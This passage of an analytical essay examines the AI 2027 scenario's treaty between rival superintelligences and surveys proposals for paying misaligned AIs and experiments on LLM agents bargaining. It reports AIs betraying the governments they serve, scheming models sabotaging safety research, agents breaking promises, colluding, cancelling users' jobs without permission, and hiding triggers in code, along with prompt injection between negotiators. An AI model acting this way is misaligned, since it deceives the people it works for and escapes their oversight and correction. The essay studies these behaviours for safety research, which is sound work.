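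Later generations will bear most of the burden. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that the Earth belongs to the living, and that every law should expire after 19 years so that no generation binds the next. Every lasting peace breaks this rule, but the people it binds also benefit from it, and some of them would not exist if there had been a war. Later governments can usually renegotiate a treaty or repudiate a debt, but nobody can renegotiate with Consensus-1.

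The United States and China also may not own the space they are dividing. Both are parties to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids any nation to appropriate space. American officials could legitimately promise that their country would not compete for some region, but Consensus-1 would presumably enforce the division against everyone, including countries that took no part in the bargain. Kokotajlo and colleagues also list property rights in space among the matters to be decided collectively in 2029, when the AIs have already decided much of it.

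### A promise that humans cannot correct

Safer-4 cannot honestly promise much by itself, because a later president could order it to break the deal. Wei Dai gave the same reason against merging with an AI that humans can correct. Consensus-1 solves this problem by taking the decision away from the overseers, but this also takes away their ability to fix a mistake.

The Americans could instead try offering DeepCent-2 something in return for the right to correct Consensus-1. In the earlier bargaining figures, America has a five in six chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. DeepCent-2 can then expect 13 percent of space from a war, and Nash's rule gives it 23 percent. If humans can change Consensus-1, DeepCent-2 has to allow for the chance that they will use that power to take back its share.

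| Chance that humans take DeepCent-2's share back | Share it needs to be equally well off |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 47% |

At 25 percent, an honest American government gives up about 8 percent of space for the right of correction, which may be worthwhile. The earlier figures for the chain of checks on Consensus-1 imply a 19 percent chance of a mistake somewhere. If such a mistake would deprive humans of their entire share, giving up 8 percent of space is worthwhile as long as they could find and repair about half of these mistakes. They might not manage that, because by 2028 they already cannot follow what their AIs are doing.

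A less demanding compromise would allow changes that both sides approve. They could then fix mistakes that hurt everyone, though DeepCent-2 would veto fixing any that helped it. The two sides could also limit what is permanent. Consensus-1 might irrevocably guard the boundary in space and the peace on Earth, while everything else it does could still be corrected. DeepCent-2 probably would not object much, since it cares little about how humans govern themselves.

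### A quarter of the universe, or a war

The AI Futures Project ends its 2026 scenario with humanity "forever foreclosed from three-fourths of its potential". Whether avoiding a war was worth this loss depends on how much better a larger future is. One estimate is that the universe's resources could support 10<sup>54</sup> human lives. If value grows in proportion to the number of lives, keeping a quarter of space preserves a quarter of the value. If value grows with the logarithm of that number, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount, keeping a quarter preserves almost all of the value.

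| How value grows with the number of lives | Value kept by the deal | Expected value of fighting, with a 10% chance of losing everything | Highest risk of defeat worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 25% | 90% | 75% |
| With the logarithm | 98.9% | 90% | 1.1% |

The deal is a disaster on the proportional view and a relief on the logarithmic one. Neither view gives special weight to the people a war would kill. Many moral theories do, because those people already exist and have a claim to go on living, while the people who might have lived in the lost galaxies will never exist to feel the loss. Elara-3 also represents a government whose citizens would die in such a war.

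Using the word "potential" assumes that space is wasted on Agent-4 and Deep-2. Their civilisations might have some value. But the deal raises their expected share of space from 10 to 75 percent, so on the proportional view it is an improvement only if they would use space at least as well as humans would.

The proportional view also makes the promise very tempting to break. If Consensus-1 failed a century later, its human supporters could quadruple what they had by taking the rest. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have good reason to distrust even a sincere holder of this view who was bound only by a promise.

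### Dealing with misaligned AIs earlier and more openly

Since 2024, several researchers have proposed that humans themselves make deals with misaligned AIs, before the AIs are powerful enough to demand galaxies. The most ambitious legal proposal is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), which the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein first circulated in 2024. They argue that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might then develop a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes.

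Salib and Goldstein's argument starts from an ordinary sale. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets a payoff of 5, and the seller gets 0. If both keep the deal they get 3 each, and if neither does they get 1 each, so both have reason to cheat and no sale takes place. A court that awards damages reduces the cheat's payoff to 2, and both sides then prefer to keep the deal. Salib and Goldstein think billions of small trades like this would make peace more valuable to AIs and humans than attacking each other.

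Salib and Goldstein reject a single large contract in which AIs and humans promise not to fight, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case. Consensus-1 is meant to be a court that survives. Salib and Goldstein propose a less drastic alternative, but it works only for moderately powerful AIs that still gain from trading with people. They would also deny AIs any right to self-improvement, unrestricted copying or full privacy.

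In June 2025, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris made a narrower proposal in *Making deals with early schemers*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It concerns AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI has poor alternatives to a deal, because its developers will soon replace it with a more capable model that may not share its goals. Under the proposal, the developers would compensate the AI for revealing its misalignment, ending its sabotage of safety research and reporting security flaws.

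The developer would pay by donating to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools could show whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would have to trust the trustees more than the company. Stastny and colleagues also want companies to build a record of paying small rewards promptly. They do not expect deals to work with most AIs that could plausibly take over, which would need enormous offers and might ignore them anyway.

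Lukas Finnveden, also at Redwood Research, calculated how much distrust reduces the value of a large offer. Suppose humans offer an AI half of all future resources, they have an even chance of keeping their word, and the AI halves the value again because it cannot check the evidence. The offer is then worth about an eighth of the future, enough to dissuade an AI with roughly a 10 percent chance of takeover. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Finnveden is hesitant about giving up this much. Elara-3 gives up one and a half times as much to opponents with the same chance of takeover.

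Finnveden is more hopeful about AIs that want different things and struggle to coordinate, because humans can offer one of them a better deal than its rivals can. Humans could pay an AI $1 billion for convincing evidence of misalignment and let it spend the money on anything that does not increase the risk of takeover. A rough calculation in the notes suggests that a company promising AIs a tenth of its shares might reduce the overall chance of an AI takeover by about 0.1 percentage points.

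Under one of Finnveden's rules for compensating AIs, any AI that helped humans would receive enough that it did not regret helping. But a ruthless AI that wanted paperclips would get more than a decent one that wanted staples, because the decent AI would need less persuading. In the worst case, AIs might make themselves more aggressive to get more.

Present-day AIs have good reason to doubt any offer, because researchers constantly test them in invented situations. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden suggests that companies should never deceive an AI about deals, and should choose a special phrase to use only when telling the truth. Companies would also compensate AIs for harm they suffered by helping, but only up to a limit, so an AI that gave up an 80 percent chance of ruling the world could not expect 80 percent of the future in return.

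Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules a company could adopt. The company would block outsiders from using the special phrase, review every use each quarter and publish the results. It would also save the weights of every model it deployed so it could compensate them later. The draft firmly commits the company to honesty but only states an intention to compensate models, because the details of compensation are unsettled.

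Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic offered the model Claude 3 Opus a small deal. It could object to its task instead of deceiving them. It accepted more than 75 percent of the time, and they donated $4,000 on its behalf. The money made no more difference than the chance to take its objection to Fish, who is responsible for model welfare at Anthropic.

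Transformer points out that if an AI learns it can earn $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming, it might scheme more and keep a record of it. Salib thinks the bargain may also be bad for the AI, since confessing gives its developers a reason to change it or hold it back.

Others doubt that a company has the right to make such offers. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that nobody alive can commit the resources of the far future. One reader added that technology companies in the San Francisco Bay Area have no political or moral authority to negotiate for their country or humanity. A reader of Finnveden's notes worried that companies would make promises they could not guarantee, which would damage the credibility of all human promises. The taxonomy therefore favours payments that an AI can receive soon and nobody can take back. These also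 bind later generations much less than a share of space would.

A policy like this might have helped Beijing. DeepCent-2 cannot safely ask for a better deal, but Stastny and colleagues want developers to raise the subject regularly, so it would not have to. The taxonomy suggests telling even aligned models to negotiate as though they were misaligned, so that negotiating does not reveal which models are. In January 2028, DeepCent already suspects DeepCent-1, which has no army to bargain with and no American offer to compare with DeepCent's. By July, DeepCent-2 has both, and no fund that a company could set up would match a share of the galaxies.

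## What experiments show about bargaining between today's AI agents

Researchers have tested deals between AI agents using points, shared budgets and imaginary territory, so the experiments don't reproduce the stakes in *AI 2027*, where AIs can gain galaxies and betray governments. They can still test parts of those bargains, such as whether AIs keep promises that nothing enforces and whether one AI can tell what another's code will do. Nearly all the agents are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which take instructions in ordinary English.

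### Cooperation with and without enforcement

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player is tempted to defect. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs of 0 to 3 points used earlier. They told every model to maximise its own points, so the players were as selfish as Agent-5 and DeepCent-2. When the models played only once and nothing enforced a deal, the newer ones almost always defected, but GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

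Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that might support cooperation. They also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gains that the models achieved | Share after users switch to better-scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| One game, nothing added | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
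| Changing partners, with a record of past behaviour | 23–32% | Not measured |
| A mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The mediator is the closest parallel to Consensus-1. Each model proposes a public rule that the mediator would follow when playing for anyone who delegates their decision to it. The models vote on the proposals, and each then chooses whether to delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Each player gets 2 points if both delegate, and a player who doesn't delegate gets at most 1 if the other does.

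Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash achieved 76 to 87 percent of the possible gains with a mediator, but GPT-4o achieved only 24 percent. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that handing over was best but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

Under a contract, players agree to pay each other depending on what they do. In the prisoner's dilemma, making a defector pay the other player 2 points is enough to deter defection, because defecting gains only 1. Some contracts divided the gains unevenly. One version of Gemini earned 114 percent of what each player would get if everyone cooperated, while Claude, which was sometimes too generous, earned 56 percent.

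These results support the scenario's assumption that selfish AIs will use an enforcer if they have one. They also make the unenforced pact of 2028 look less hopeless, since agents that played repeatedly with the same partner achieved more than half of the possible gains. But each of those games had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, whereas Agent-5 could end its dealings with DeepCent-2 for good by taking over.

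### Promises that nothing enforces

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models would keep a public promise when they could break it in private. In one of its six games, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish brings 5 points of enjoyment and costs 2, while an expensive one brings 10 and costs 8. Each diner ends up with 3 points if all five order the cheap dish, but only 2 if they all order the expensive one. Each is still tempted to switch to the expensive dish, because it brings 5 more points of enjoyment and the diner pays only a fifth of the extra cost.

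The models broke their promises 57 percent of the time on average, ranging from 29 percent for a small Qwen model to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. They did so 73 percent of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38 percent of the time when the gain came at the group's expense. Their written reasoning mostly showed little sign that they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had assigned the promises, and models may be less likely to keep promises they didn't choose to make.

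In a companion study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the agents make their own promises. Groups of five played for ten rounds, and in each round every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. GPT-5.2 broke 97 percent of its promises in the restaurant game, but only 15 percent in a game where everyone's reward depended on whoever worked least. Claude Opus 4.6 broke between 0 and 62 percent of its promises, depending on the game, and Llama 4 Maverick between 10 and 99 percent. Where promise-breaking was most common, the agents had usually written in their private plans that they would do it.

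Some of the broken promises did no harm. The Llama agents repeatedly said they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so they got almost the full 3 points each. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their promises about as often, but they all ordered the expensive dish and got 2 points each.

In groups that mixed models from different developers, some models treated an announcement as binding and others treated it as empty talk. As a result, some earned more than others from the first round, and the gap lasted through all ten rounds. Two AIs from rival countries might misunderstand each other in the same way. If Agent-5's honesty depended as heavily on the payoffs as these models' did, DeepCent-2 also could not learn much from watching Agent-5 keep its word when little was at stake.

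### Bluffing in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced an action and secretly chose the one they would actually take. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced on 72 to 75 percent of turns, and Gemini did so on half. When little was at stake, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. Once a simulated crisis became nuclear, most of its actions went further than it had announced. An opponent that trusted Claude because of its early record would have been badly misled.

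GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. It was restrained without one and lost all four of its games against other models, but it won six out of eight games with a deadline. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. A random accident built into the simulation escalated this to all-out war. Fearon's model of shifting power predicts attacks like this, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 threaten such an attack in the 2026 scenario.

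The games match that scenario less well on how easily the AIs settle. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which the models did about 7 percent of the time. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, whereas Elara-3 gives up three quarters of space when threatened.

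Payne's games had no Consensus-1 to enforce a settlement, so a model that made a concession had no guarantee of getting anything in return. The crises with deadlines also had different plots from those without, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the deadline from that of the plot. The sample was small, with 21 games in total and only six between each pair of models.

### Reading another agent's program

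The AIs in the scenario inspect the code of their joint successor so that they don't have to rely on promises. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested a simple version of this kind of code inspection. They showed models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. They then replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, without changing what the programs did.

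| Model, reasoning step by step | Correct with the original names | Correct with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 84% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 75% | 66% |

Obscure code generally reduced the weaker models' accuracy more. This is a bad sign for DeepCent-2, because the code that Agent-4 writes for Agent-5 is long and obscure. Even the best model tested was wrong about one program in eight, and it had to answer only one question about each. Programs that made random choices were even harder to predict.

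In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and could read the opponent's last program before writing the next. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone and some to use deception where it helped. Only the copies told to use deception often wrote code meant to mislead opponents, but they did not score much better than their opponents. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round, and after that the copies mostly adapted to what their opponents had done.

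Watching behaviour worked well enough there because the game restarted every round. An AI that has handed its chips over to Consensus-1 has no next round in which to correct a mistake. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that their agents had full access to each other's code, and that they did not test whether agents could prove anything about it.

### What a better negotiator gains

Nash assumed two equally skilled bargainers. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the strategies differ. They recruited 253 people to write instructions for AI negotiators, which then held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. Friendly agents reached agreement more often but got less from each deal, while dominant agents got more. In negotiations over several issues, friendly agents still earned more overall, because fewer of their negotiations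 ended without a deal.

This resembles the bargaining theory, in which the side with more reason to avoid a breakdown gets a smaller share. Some entrants also used prompt injection, slipping instructions for the other AI into the conversation. A superintelligence might have subtler ways to manipulate its opponent, and a treaty that one side was tricked into would be a poor basis for a lasting division.

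All the negotiators ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the contest measured differences in instructions rather than intelligence. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested a larger mismatch, in which nine fairly small language models haggled over freight prices against programs designed for the job. Against the two strongest programs, the language models lost clearly in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. If Safer-4 is that far ahead of DeepCent-2 in bargaining skill, DeepCent-2 may get much less than its military strength would suggest.

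### One agent for everyone

Two AIs might also want a joint successor because dealing with each other is wasteful. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with a team of agents, one for each user. The users shared a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar, and could not all have what they wanted. The agents in a team could message each other.

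| Task, and how the researchers scored it | Claude Opus 5: one agent / a team | Claude Sonnet 5: one agent / a team |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget (share of the best possible result) | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Adding code to a project before a deadline (share of the best possible result) | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Fitting urgent patients into a full calendar, from scattered information (success rate) | 85% / 70% | 60% / 45% |

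As the teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything with the computing budget fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission, though Opus 5 agents never did. When agents arranged group meals and trips, more than half of the Claude teams made at least one unsupported claim about a person.

Consensus-1 would avoid this kind of waste, but separate agents can avoid much of it too. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic's agents firmer instructions about booking urgent patients, the Opus 5 team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71 to 95 percent, compared with 84 percent for the single agent. For the computing budget, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent when they had a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first.

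The comparison also leaves out the bargaining over a merged AI's goals, because the researchers set the single agent's goal and gave it everyone's requests.

### Many copies of one model

*AI 2027* treats each AI as a single bargainer, although Safer-4 is almost a million copies working at once. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that a team of copies of one model can behave quite differently from a single copy. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both.

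A single copy of Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught about 59 percentage points more of the cases than a team of nine copies, one managing and eight writing code. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. In teams, each agent tended to keep to its own part of the work, so fewer tested the whole program or fixed the dangers they noticed. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to write down the safety requirements and give one agent the authority to enforce them.

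Safer-4's copies would have to divide up the work on chips, software and the treaty in a similar way. Even if every copy were aligned, they could leave a dangerous flaw in Consensus-1 because it fell outside each copy's task. The teams in the experiments shared a goal and had no opponent, so they are not direct evidence of how two rivals would bargain. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 finding by investigators from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated and acted together. Those agents all worked for one company, so this is also weak evidence about rivals.

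### Loyalty to users and to related models

DeepCent-2's betrayal raises the question of whether an agent will stay loyal to the person it negotiates for. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) sets out a test in which a user gives an agent private information, such as a price limit, and the agent deals with an outsider who doesn't have that information. The agent fails if it leaks the information, gives way under pressure, concedes in a document what it held back in conversation, or refuses to do anything.

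An agent could fail in all these ways through carelessness or weakness, but DeepCent-2 betrays Beijing because Safer-4's offer serves DeepCent-2's aims better than loyalty would. Testing for that kind of betrayal would require an agent with its own aims and an outsider able to satisfy them. Experiments on collusion come closer to such a test. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) notes that earlier studies had shown agents colluding when they had an incentive or a channel for it.

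Carlsmith's suggestion that similarly trained AIs might side with each other has some support. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that models show more regard for models in their own family, but did not establish how far this could lead them to collude.

Such loyalty may not last when an agent can gain by acting for itself. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) put 18 OpenAI and Claude models into small societies with arbitrary group labels. Models that favoured their own group because of the label alone stopped doing so once they could keep the points for themselves. Agents showed stronger favouritism after watching group members favour each other, but this almost disappeared when they saw members treating everyone equally. On this evidence, common ancestry would be a much weaker basis for cooperation between DeepCent-2 and Agent-5 than a deal.

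### What the experiments leave untested

All these studies measure willingness to cooperate, skill or honesty in small games and routine tasks. None required the agents to build their own way of enforcing commitments, as the AIs in *AI 2027* have to. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, the researchers' software carried out every contract, so the agents didn't have to work out whether they could trust the enforcer.

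The agents also played only for points, and most of the games gave them the exact point value of each outcome. If breaking a promise could get a model shut down, it might be more careful with its promises, or it might lie more readily.

The models were also far from superhuman, and the results show no trend that could be extended to Agent-5. Newer models cooperated less than GPT-4o when nothing enforced a deal, but made much better use of a mediator. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between one agent and a team on one of Srinivasan and colleagues' tasks, and the smallest on another.

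Researchers could get closer to the scenario with existing models. They could ask a strong model and a weak one from different developers to write a program together that divides a prize between them, and reward the strong model for hiding a trigger that gives it the whole prize. They would measure how often the weak model found the trigger, and whether it refused to sign when it could not understand the code.
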